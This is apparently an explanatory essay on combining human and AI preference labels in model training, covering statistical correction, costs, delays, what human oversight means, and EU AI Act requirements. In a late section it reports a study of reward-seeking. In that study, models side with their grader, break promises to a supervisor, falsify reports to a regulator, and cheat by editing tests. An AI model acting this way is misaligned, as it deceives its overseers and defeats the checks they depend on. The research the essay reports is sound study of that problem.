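compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the judge. The human labels do the work of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 times as many. In this best case the factor is always twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches 2 as the model approaches perfection. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, which makes counting the judge's mistakes nearly as hard as counting the model's.

The limit is higher for more accurate judges. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model can multiply the value of human labels by up to four. The limit also does not apply to the length example above, because people pick the longer answer in 52% of pairs while the judge agrees with them in 80% or 92%.

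High agreement does not guarantee that a judge's labels are useful. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge's labels will be correct 90.5% of the time and unbiased on average, but they will contain no information about which answers are right.

Leaving the AI judge uncorrected can be worse. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. Any other question a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks the model's answer as wrong. The judge therefore ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

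In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Gains rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts, and the factor then also slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers in place of experts, the factor was always below 2.

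The theorem applies to estimating one number, the average score of a finished model. It doesn't contradict Pham's fourfold reduction in human labels, because a policy in training can apply what it learns from one pair to others. But developers also need to evaluate the models they train, and the limit applies whenever their newest model is at least as good as the judge.

### Choosing which pairs people judge

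Developers can send people the pairs where human judgement is likely to help most, rather than a random sample, and leave the rest to an AI judge. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system for this called HyPER. They collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if trained on a given mixture of the two. The system then chooses the mixture with the best prediction.

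Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench, a standard test, than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. They were also 2–3% better at choosing the best of several answers on other benchmarks. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. They were not better than AI labels on every prompt, since the mixtures outperformed the all-human dataset.

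Routing makes the difference estimator harder to use, because the pairs people judge are no longer typical. Suppose the AI judge is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs and overstates the preference for length by 30 points on those, but by only 2.5 points on the other 8,000. The overall gap is still 8 points. If people judge only the unsure pairs and the developer corrects only those, the estimate falls from 62% to 56% and misses the remaining 2 points. If people judge 300 of the unsure pairs and 200 of the others, the developer can weight each group's gap by its size:

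62% − (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2.5)% = 54%.

Every pair must therefore have some known chance of reaching a person, as in sampled oversight.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, calculate the best chance of selecting each item for human feedback on a fixed budget. Two AI models each predict a value for every item, such as how polite a request is. A person can say which prediction is closer or supply the true value, which costs more. The method uses a small labelled set to work out which items would most reduce the final estimate's variance, and gives those items a higher chance of selection. Some of the budget has to go on true values, because a comparison shows which prediction is closer but not how far off both are. Without true values, the estimate may not approach the right answer however many comparisons people make.

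A simpler signal is the gap between an AI judge's scores for the two answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had about nine people rate each answer to 100 prompts, either as text or as speech, and compared their ratings with an AI's. People agreed more with one another when the AI's scores were further apart. A single human rating matched the whole panel's preference 76–78% of the time in the group of prompts with the widest AI gaps, but only 49–52% of the time, about chance, in the group with the narrowest gaps.

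The team suggests using two raters when the AI gap is wide and three when it is narrow. This directs human effort to the pairs where people disagree. It helps less with pairs where the AI is confidently wrong, because a judge that strongly overrates length will also produce wide gaps. Finding these errors still requires random checks of the wide-gap pairs.

Some routing systems never consult a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* sends the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about to a more capable AI judge. This worked better than sending the judge random pairs at the same cost. The scheme may well improve the labels, but it cannot detect errors that the judge and the reward model share.

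### When the human sample misleads

The difference estimator moves the AI average towards the human sample, so it carries over any bias in that sample. Broukhim and colleagues found that their raters favoured whichever answer came second and gave higher ratings to longer answers, more so in text than in speech. If haste led the people in the first example to overrate length by 5 points, the true figure would be 49%, not 54%. Adding AI labels would make the developer more confident in the 54% without correcting the error.

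Workers who use chatbots cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose a quarter of the 500 "human" verdicts are copies of the AI judge's own. The measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 6, and the corrected estimate rises to 56%. If every verdict were a copy, the gap would be zero and the judge would appear to agree perfectly with people.

The gap can also disappear because the AI was trained on the human labels. A model trained on 1,250 human labels will reproduce many of them, so comparing it with those same labels makes it look more accurate than it is on new pairs. When Pham and colleagues had the image generator label pairs for its own training, correction raised the generator's score only from 21.79 to 21.84. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the labels used for correction out of the AI labeler's training data.

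Random mistakes by human raters do not bias the estimate if they are equally common in both directions, but each one has a large effect. With 500 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 AI-labelled ones, a single human label has 20 times the weight of an AI label in the debiased loss. Several people may therefore need to judge each pair. Broukhim's team put the reliability of a single rater at 0.24 for text, and that of an average over about nine raters at 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that ratings depend only on the answer.

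An accurate overall correction can hide errors that cancel. If the judge overrates long answers to cooking questions by 20 points and underrates long answers to equally common mathematics questions by 20 points, the measured gap is zero and the estimated overall average is correct. But a policy trained on the AI labels will learn to favor long answers too much in cooking and too little in mathematics, unless the human sample contains enough pairs from each subject to correct them separately. The sample can't correct errors too rare to appear in it.

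The gap between the AI judge's labels and human labels can also change as the policy changes. The human sample then goes out of date, as other stored labels do, and developers need to collect new human labels on the policy's current answers.

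## Cost and delay

How often developers can collect new human labels depends on the price of each label, the number they need, and the delay between a behaviour and its label. These can change separately. Hiring more labellers shortens the delay without lowering the price per label. Choosing pairs well reduces the number of labels needed, though labellers still read at the same speed.

### The price of a verdict

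In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. The team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were already comparable, the team saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

Chatbot answers take longer to judge. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed people comparing long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. A comparison took 419 seconds, about 100 times as long as in 2017. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid workers on Prolific £9 ($12) an hour to label TikTok comments. At that rate, a 419-second comparison costs about $1.40.

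Experts cost more, even when they work quickly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal documents. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single document against a list of criteria took 4.73. The team valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at law firms, so a comparison was worth about $4 or $32 respectively. These figures are estimates of value, not wages, and much of the work was unpaid.

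The lawyers may have saved time by taking shortcuts. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang's team had lawyers judge some pairs again with the lengths reversed. The team estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. However, a longer legal document may be more thorough.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) timed experts grading work in their own occupations for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the 404 minutes it took to do the task from scratch. At median wages, the grading time was worth about $86, which is probably an underestimate because the experts were unusually experienced. Grading can cost more in medicine. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists,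 with some labelling tasks taking several hours.

AI verdicts usually cost much less than human ones. On the TikTok comments, a label from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001, compared with $0.083 for a person's. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had AI judges rate answers on individual criteria. Three inexpensive language models cost about $0.37 to $4.10 per 1,000 verdicts. Jev, a "decision model" that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, cost about $0.01 per 1,000. Judging two answers on five criteria takes ten verdicts, so a comparison by one of the language models would cost about 0.4 to 4 cents.

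The most expensive models can cost more per label than a crowd worker. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling opinions in text, puts GPT-5.2 Pro at about $0.36 per example, assuming each example takes 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Crowd workers cost about £0.41 ($0.55) per example for three labels, so each label cost about half as much as the model's. A self-hosted model would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

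Advertised prices also leave out the cost of discarded work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers also paid unreliable workers whose answers they threw away. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the crowd's advertised price but less than its price for usable examples.

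### How many verdicts a run needs

The table applies these times and rates to 100,000 comparisons, assuming that the developer keeps every label.

| What the labeller compares | Time per comparison | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips, at the US minimum wage | 4 seconds | 111 | $800 |
| Long chatbot answers, at $12 an hour | 419 seconds | 11,600 | $140,000 |
| Legal documents, at $125 an hour | 1.92 minutes | 3,200 | $400,000 |
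| Legal documents, at $1,000 an hour | 1.92 minutes | 3,200 | $3.2 million |
| Professional work, at median wages | 109 minutes | 182,000 | $8.6 million |
| Any answers, with an inexpensive AI judge and five criteria | seconds | none for people | $370–$4,100 |

One person could compare the short clips in three weeks, but comparing the long answers would take six people a year. The legal figures are probably too low because they use the median time, and some comparisons took much longer. The lawyers worked for 242 hours in total, but would have worked for about 170 if every judgement in the study had taken the median time for its type.

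Reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than this. A run might need 10 million, one for each answer the policy writes. At 419 seconds per answer, people would need about 1.16 million hours to judge them all, or a year's work for 580 people. Even at 4 seconds per answer, they would need about 11,100 hours. The next table shows how much human work each kind of label would require for this run, using the time and hourly rate for long answers.

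| Where the 10 million rewards come from | New human verdicts | Hours | Cost of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges every answer | 10,000,000 | 1,160,000 | $14 million |
| Reward model trained on live labels | 100,000 | 11,600 | $140,000 |
| Reward model trained on stored labels | 0 | 0 | already paid |
| Sampled oversight at Christiano's rate of 0.001% | 100 | 12 | $140 |
| AI judge, with a human check of 500 answers | 500 | 58 | $700 |

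At one verdict per answer, the AI judge would add $3,700 to $41,000. Sampled oversight looks almost free only because the table leaves out the cost of the predictor. A hundred verdicts would hardly be enough to train a predictor from scratch, so a developer would already need a good model of the overseer.

A reward model makes training practical because it can apply what it learned from each label to many texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most 60,000 human labels for a run in which the policy wrote 2 million texts, or about one label for every 33. Labellers chose the best of four texts at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more alternatives.

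Developers can reduce the number of labels further by choosing pairs carefully. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models. They then used a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to pick two answers likely to differ greatly in quality. Training a policy with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs worked better than training it on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of a full dataset collected without this selection.

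An AI judge supplied all the labels in these experiments, so the saving might be different with human labelers. The method also moves some of the cost to computing, because 30 models have to answer every prompt.

Melikidze's team also tested labelling pairs without any verdicts, by always marking a large model's answer as better than a small model's. Policies trained on these labels had the highest average score of any method in the main comparison. But reward models trained on them improved by only 0.10 on a standard test, compared with 0.28 for those trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by the AI judge.

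Another way to save money is to get more information from each reading. CH-Wang's annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked, which increased the time per comparison from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the version before it. This produced about ten pairs for each pair a person had compared. The extra labels are derived, since nobody checked that the rewrites were better. Still, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the rewrites to one trained on ordinary comparisons.

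Developers may need more labels as a policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes how Meta trained a chatbot, reports that annotators more often judged two answers about equally good when newer versions of the model had written them. The developer then learns less from each label for the same price.

### Why training cannot wait for people

A developer with unlimited money would still face delays. Suppose the 10 million rewards are spread over 10,000 updates, each using 1,000 new answers. With 1,000 people on duty at all hours, every answer could have its own reader. But each update would take at least 419 seconds, because the policy has to be updated on one set of answers before it generates the next. The run would take more than 48 days, and the computers would be idle for most of that time. In practice it would take longer, because each update would have to wait for the slowest of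 the 1,000 readers.

AI judges cause delays too. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, about 5,000 verdicts took 29 seconds with Jev, but from 14 minutes to an hour and three-quarters with the language models. A developer can shorten the wait by sending more requests at once.

Ziegler's team tried to collect human labels continuously while training language models. Their program set a target number of labels for each point in training and paused when the labellers fell behind. To keep the labellers busy, it always had at least 1,000 requests waiting, so even live labels were somewhat out of date. At the average rate of one label per 33 texts, the policy would write about 33,000 more texts while a request moved through the queue.

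The effort was worthwhile for some tasks. When the team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on continuously collected labels 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the starting model's summaries. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, the two approaches worked equally well.

Continuous collection also made it harder to check the labels. By the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to judge whether a summary is accurate. It noticed the problem too late to correct it, and partly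 blamed how hard it is to control quality during live collection.

### Collecting labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect labels in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains and having people judge new answers between rounds of training. Labelling can then take days without delaying individual updates, which leaves time to find and remove bad labels before they affect training.

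Batches also make the age of the labelled behaviour predictable. If labelling takes L days and a new batch arrives every T days, the latest batch's behaviour is about L days old when the reward model first learns from it, and L + T days old just before the next batch arrives. In the sentiment study, crowd workers finished each round of labelling within two days. With weekly batches and a two-day labelling time, the newest labelled behaviour would always be between two and nine days old.

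Meta collected more than 1 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 71,000 a week. If each comparison had taken 419 seconds, the work would have required more than 200 people working full time.

Meta's later work on AI characters followed a slower schedule. The batches that Nie and colleagues used to test their reward models had cut-off dates of 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, leaving gaps of 25, 31 and 41 days. Even after the shortest gap, a reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing on the next batch. The team also needed seven-day live trials to learn whether users found new versions of the characters more engaging.

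An expert who needs two hours to compare two reports can't supply a reward for an update that takes seconds, but the verdict can still help train the next reward model or show whether a finished model is good enough to release. Under sampled oversight, a slow verdict can also improve later predictions, and Christiano considers the extra time for deliberation an advantage.

### Paying for the checks

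When an inexpensive AI judge labels the data, having people check a sample can cost more than the labels. Labelling 100,000 pairs of long answers this way costs between $370 and $4,100, and having people check 500 of those pairs costs about $700. The total is still far below the $140,000 that human labels would cost. Repeating the check for each of 15 model versions, the number in Meta's character project, would require 7,500 human verdicts, take about 870 hours and cost $10,500.

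Looking for rare errors costs much more. If an error affects 1,000 of the 10 million rewards, a 95% chance of catching it requires 30,000 random checks. At 419 seconds each, these checks would take 3,500 hours and cost $42,000, more than it would cost to have any of the three inexpensive language models judge all 10 million answers.

Using a second AI judge to check the first is cheaper but misses many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the mistakes the judge Jev made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. Sending Jev's least certain cases to a language model therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

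Expert work offers the largest potential savings, but it is also the most expensive to check. Patwardhan's team built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. They offer it as a cheaper alternative, not a full substitute. At $86 each, 500 expert checks would cost $43,000 and take about 900 hours. That is a small fraction of the $8.6 million needed for 100,000 expert comparisons, but a developer who chose an AI judge because experts were too expensive may be reluctant to pay it.

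Skipping the checks saves a developer money only until an error has consequences. Meta, for example, needed a live trial to discover that the twelfth version of its characters was less engaging than one of its reward models had indicated.

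## What is left of human oversight

Human checks on a judge or reward model cost money, but they also support the claim that people oversee the training. Developers use "oversight" for quite different activities.

Christiano and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2017 paper that asking about less than 1% of the policy's behaviour "reduces the cost of human oversight". Overseeing here means looking at two clips and choosing one. The paper's formal description calls the labeller a "human overseer", and the method saves labour by consulting her less often. Using her judgements directly as the reward would have been "prohibitively expensive", so the team set out to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

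Bai and colleagues write in the abstract of *Constitutional AI* that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". This applies only to harmlessness, which people oversee by writing instructions for an AI judge, without having to look at a pair of answers.

Anthropic has also described the same method differently. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes "replacing human feedback" with feedback from AI models. On an earlier page about Claude's constitution, the company attributes its harmlessness results "purely" to "AI supervision". These descriptions are consistent only if people oversee the rules and the AI supervises the answers.

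### Four functions of an overseer

An overseer can do at least four things:

- *Specification*: telling the system what people want.
- *Noticing*: spotting problems that nobody foresaw.
- *Intervention*: changing the outcome or stopping it.
- *Accountability*: answering for the result when others ask who decided and why.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does all four oversight tasks in a single lesson. In preference-based training, different people do them, and some may not get done.

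| Function | Live labels | Stored labels | Sampled oversight | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes, through examples | Yes, but as people judged at the time | Yes, where the predictions are right | Yes, in words that the judge has to interpret |
| Noticing | Partly, because people see a small share of current behaviour | Only problems in older behaviour | Common problems, but seldom rare ones | No, unless someone also reads the answers |
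| Intervention | Weak, because each verdict changes training slightly | Weak, because labellers cannot respond to new behaviour | Weak and often late, because the system acts before the person answers | Strong for the developer, who can rewrite the principles |
| Accountability | The developer answers, and records can show who gave each verdict | The same, if the records survive | The developer answers, because no person decided most cases | The developer answers for the principles and the choice of judge |

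Written principles are most useful for specifying what training is meant to achieve. Bai et al. point out that tens of thousands of human labels reveal little about the aims of training, even when published, because nobody can summarise their combined effect. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) likewise treats the existence of a readable document as one of the main differences between training on principles and training on human labels. But a reader of the principles still has to guess how the judge will apply them, whereas each human label shows clearly which response was preferred in one pair.

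The principles also depend on who writes them. Bai's team chose theirs "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research, and recommended that a wider group of people redevelop them.

People are hardest to replace at noticing unexpected problems, because nobody can write a principle about a problem they haven't thought of. Bai's team read what their overtrained models wrote, separately from labelling, and discovered that the models had become preachy. The team also warns that relying on AI supervision means automating more decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them.

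Live labellers can notice problems that a preference label doesn't record. Suppose a student with a late assignment asks for help, and both answers recommend forging a doctor's note. The labeller has to choose one, and her label records only that she preferred it. Unless the interface lets her add a comment, the developer may never learn that she saw a problem with both.

Labellers have never had much power to intervene. A contractor in 2017 who disliked what the policy was doing could only prefer another clip, and that choice was one of thousands. The developer can stop a training run at any time, whether the labels come from people or from a model, but the source of the labels affects whether the developer learns of a reason to stop.

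Principles give the developer a much larger lever. In Bai's experiment, each of the 16 principles governed about 11,400 labels.

Human labels help least with accountability. A contractor is accountable to her employer for careful work, but she can hardly be accountable to the public for a chatbot when she saw only a few hundred of its replies. That responsibility falls to the developer whether the labels come from people or an AI. Human labels do make it possible to trace a verdict to a person and the instructions she was given, whereas an AI label can be traced only to the choice of a judge and a prompt.

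### The strict argument

Someone who thinks that AI labels leave no human oversight could argue as follows:

1. A person oversees a case only if they judge it and their judgement can change its outcome.
2. When a label is derived, no person has judged the case.
3. Therefore nobody has overseen that case.

The second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from the two premises. Anyone who disagrees has to reject the first premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to.

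The first premise is quite plausible. It excludes an observer who watches everything but can't change any of it, and a manager who has the power to change anything but never looks, and most people would hesitate to call either one an overseer.

But the argument applies to much more than AI labels. People judged only about half a per cent of the policy's steps in the 2017 Atari runs, and none of the answers in InstructGPT's optimising step. By the strict standard, nobody oversaw the rest, although both projects are standard examples of training on human feedback. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that such training involves very little oversight. Human feedback then differs from AI labels only in degree, because a person judges half a per cent of the behaviour instead of none.

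"Outcome" can also mean either the label for a pair or the policy's later behaviour. A live verdict completely determines the label but has only a slight effect on the behaviour. If the behaviour is the outcome that matters, a single labeller barely oversees anything, even when she judges every pair she receives.

### Is control of the rule or the sample enough?

People can oversee a process without judging every case in it. A head examiner, for example, oversees exam marking by writing the marking scheme and rereading some of the scripts. People might oversee AI labelling in the same way, by writing the principles the AI judge applies and checking some of its verdicts.

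In the grant summary that the Future of Life Institute published, Christiano describes sampled oversight more modestly, as "an intermediate approach" between involving a person in every decision and having no oversight at all.

The reply is right about canneries because of how inspectors work. The inspector chooses the tins herself, takes them from current production, can tell when the food has spoiled and has the authority to close the factory. Training arrangements often lack one of these conditions:

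- A developer who checks a reward model only against old labels is opening last year's tins.
- A developer who writes principles and never reads the resulting answers has made a rule without enforcing it. This provides specification but no noticing.
- A reviewer who cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one will pass both, however many she reads.
- An outside reviewer may find a serious fault and have no power to make the developer act on it.

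Even a well-run sample will usually miss rare errors, as the earlier calculations showed. How much this matters depends on how much harm one error can do. A single wrong preference label does little harm, because training combines it with thousands of others. Sampling therefore suits preference labels quite well, provided someone looks for errors that lean in one direction. It suits a deployed system much less well if a single decision could be disastrous, because the person checking the sample may see that decision only afterwards or never. Then the strict argument is close to correct, and someone needs to judge the case before the system acts.

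### Whose judgement is in a live label?

Paid annotators work to a specification that the developer has written, although the strict argument treats a person's verdict as that person's own judgement. Christiano's contractors had only a sentence or two about each task, while Meta's annotators had guidelines that the company could revise.

Such instructions can change the results. Bai's team says the instruction to prefer less evasive answers is why training on human harmlessness labels did not raise a model's harmlessness score further.

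Suppose the guidelines for the late-assignment example tell annotators to prefer polite answers. An annotator who follows them will choose the polite answer even if she thinks a blunt one would serve the student better. Her label passes the changed-judgement test, since she would have chosen differently if she had found the other answer more polite. But the label records her judgement of which answer fits the guidelines, not her opinion of what the student needs.

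An annotator's label reflects both the developer's aims, as set out in the guidelines, and the annotator's own reading of the pair. When an AI judge receives the same guidelines, as in the Skywork project, its labels still reflect those aims, but its reading replaces the annotator's. This change may lose little on pairs that the guidelines clearly settle.

Replacing human annotators with an AI judge loses more oversight on pairs where the guidelines favor the wrong answer. If the guidelines reward politeness and the polite answer advises a student to invent a death in the family, a thoughtful annotator will see that politeness was the wrong test. An AI judge might see it too, but a person's objection gives the developer evidence that doesn't depend on another model's training. That evidence is useful only if annotators may depart from the guidelines or report a problem with them. If the developer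 accepts only labels that follow the guidelines exactly, annotators provide little more oversight than a competent machine would.

### What a policy learns from its grader

All these arrangements assume that the policy learns what the labels were meant to teach. It may instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

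Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that pursues the developer's aims and a model that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what the models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which an automated grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another party prefers the opposite.
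2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

If f is the behaviour in question, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, the models assumed the other parties shared it. The team also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise this as a test.

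The experiments began with trivial programming habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Documents set the grader's preference against that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or against a fictional EU law. The models tested were four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against each alternative. When the documents instead set two of the alternatives against each other, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader varied between tests and was uncertain on some.

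The researchers then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can complete its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
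|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at about the same rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. Its honesty in that condition is therefore poor evidence that it would keep a promise when nobody was grading.

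The team also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one programming habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points compared with 2. The fictional documents never mentioned cheating, so these models had apparently learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

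The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives reasons for caution. The evidence about growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The team had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that its documents were unconvincing. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

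### Human graders and automated ones

The grader in these documents was always an automated program that scores code. The team never compared a human labeller with an AI judge or trained matching models on the two kinds of label, so the study doesn't show that AI graders produce more reward-seeking than people do.

There is reason to expect the problem with human labels too, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, no matter who decides the reward. Even when a policy is trained on human feedback, its immediate grader is usually a reward model, which is also a program. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the judgement of people watching it live.

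People may still be harder to exploit than an AI judge in some ways, because they differ from one another and one may recognise a trick that the others miss. A fixed AI judge makes the same mistake every time, so the policy can keep exploiting it. To find out how much this matters, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on human verdicts and the other on an AI judge's, and then use the fictional documents to measure how strongly each favours its own grader.

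Reward-seeking also affects the human checks that developers use to correct AI labels. A reviewer who scores a sample is also a grader, so a reward-seeking policy has an incentive to work out which answers she will read. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded, not its underlying preferences. More labels, whether from humans or AI, would not necessarily fix this.

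### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. An ordinary chatbot is not on that list, but a system built from the same model to sort job applications would be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people in charge must be able to:

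- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to notice problems and intervene while a system is in use. It doesn't cover the labels used to train the system, so a developer could comply after training entirely on AI labels. Having people compare every pair during training wouldn't satisfy the rule if users had no way to override the result.

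The law comes close to the strict argument in one case. At least two competent people must each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under other law.

Training labels come under a different provision, the European Commission's *Article 10*, which requires appropriate management of the data behind high-risk systems, including where the data comes from and how it is annotated, labelled and cleaned. Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measures. None of this requires a person to give the labels. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures, and lists this separately from the oversight measures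 under Article 14.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, though it didn't change the article's wording. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

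### Making "trained on human feedback" checkable

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies that the summary must cover every stage of training, including the alignment stage, in which developers use preference labels. Developers who fail to comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

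The template partly separates human labels from AI labels. According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, feedback from AI models belongs under synthetic data, while datasets that a developer pays people to label belong under "other sources". But the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, so a developer who used a thousand human labels and a million AI labels could describe both without revealing the proportion.

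Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for developers' public summaries of training content and found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Enforcement of the duty to publish these summaries began only on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

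A developer would have to disclose considerably more for outsiders to check the claim that a model was "trained on human feedback". Some of this information has already appeared in research papers and other documents.

| What to disclose | What outsiders could check | A partial example |
|---|---|---|
| The number of labels from each source, for each aim and stage of training | How much of the verdict-giving people did, and on what | Bai and colleagues' counts of human and AI labels |
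| Which model wrote the compared answers, and when | Whether people judged anything like the policy's current behaviour | Meta's dated batches for its AI characters |
| Who the labellers were, their guidelines and their rules on using AI | Whose judgement the labels contain | OpenAI's account of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT |
| The AI judge and its full instructions | What the derived labels were supposed to favour | Anthropic's lists of principles |
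| Results of human checks on a random sample of current answers | How far the derived labels depart from people's verdicts | Meta's tests of old reward models on newer labels |
| Who could change the labels, principles or reward, and what they changed | Whether anyone used the power to intervene | Anthropic's rewriting of principles that made its models preachy |

A report that counts labels should also explain how training used them. A large share of human labels may cover only one aim, as in Bai's experiment. But a few hundred human labels can determine the average that training aims at if the developer uses them to correct AI labels.

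A disclosure is also only the developer's claim until someone tests it. If a developer says that people gave all 100,000 of its labels, an auditor could draw 300 at random and check that each has a record of the annotator, the time and the two answers shown. If all 300 do, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 100,000 labels lack such a record.

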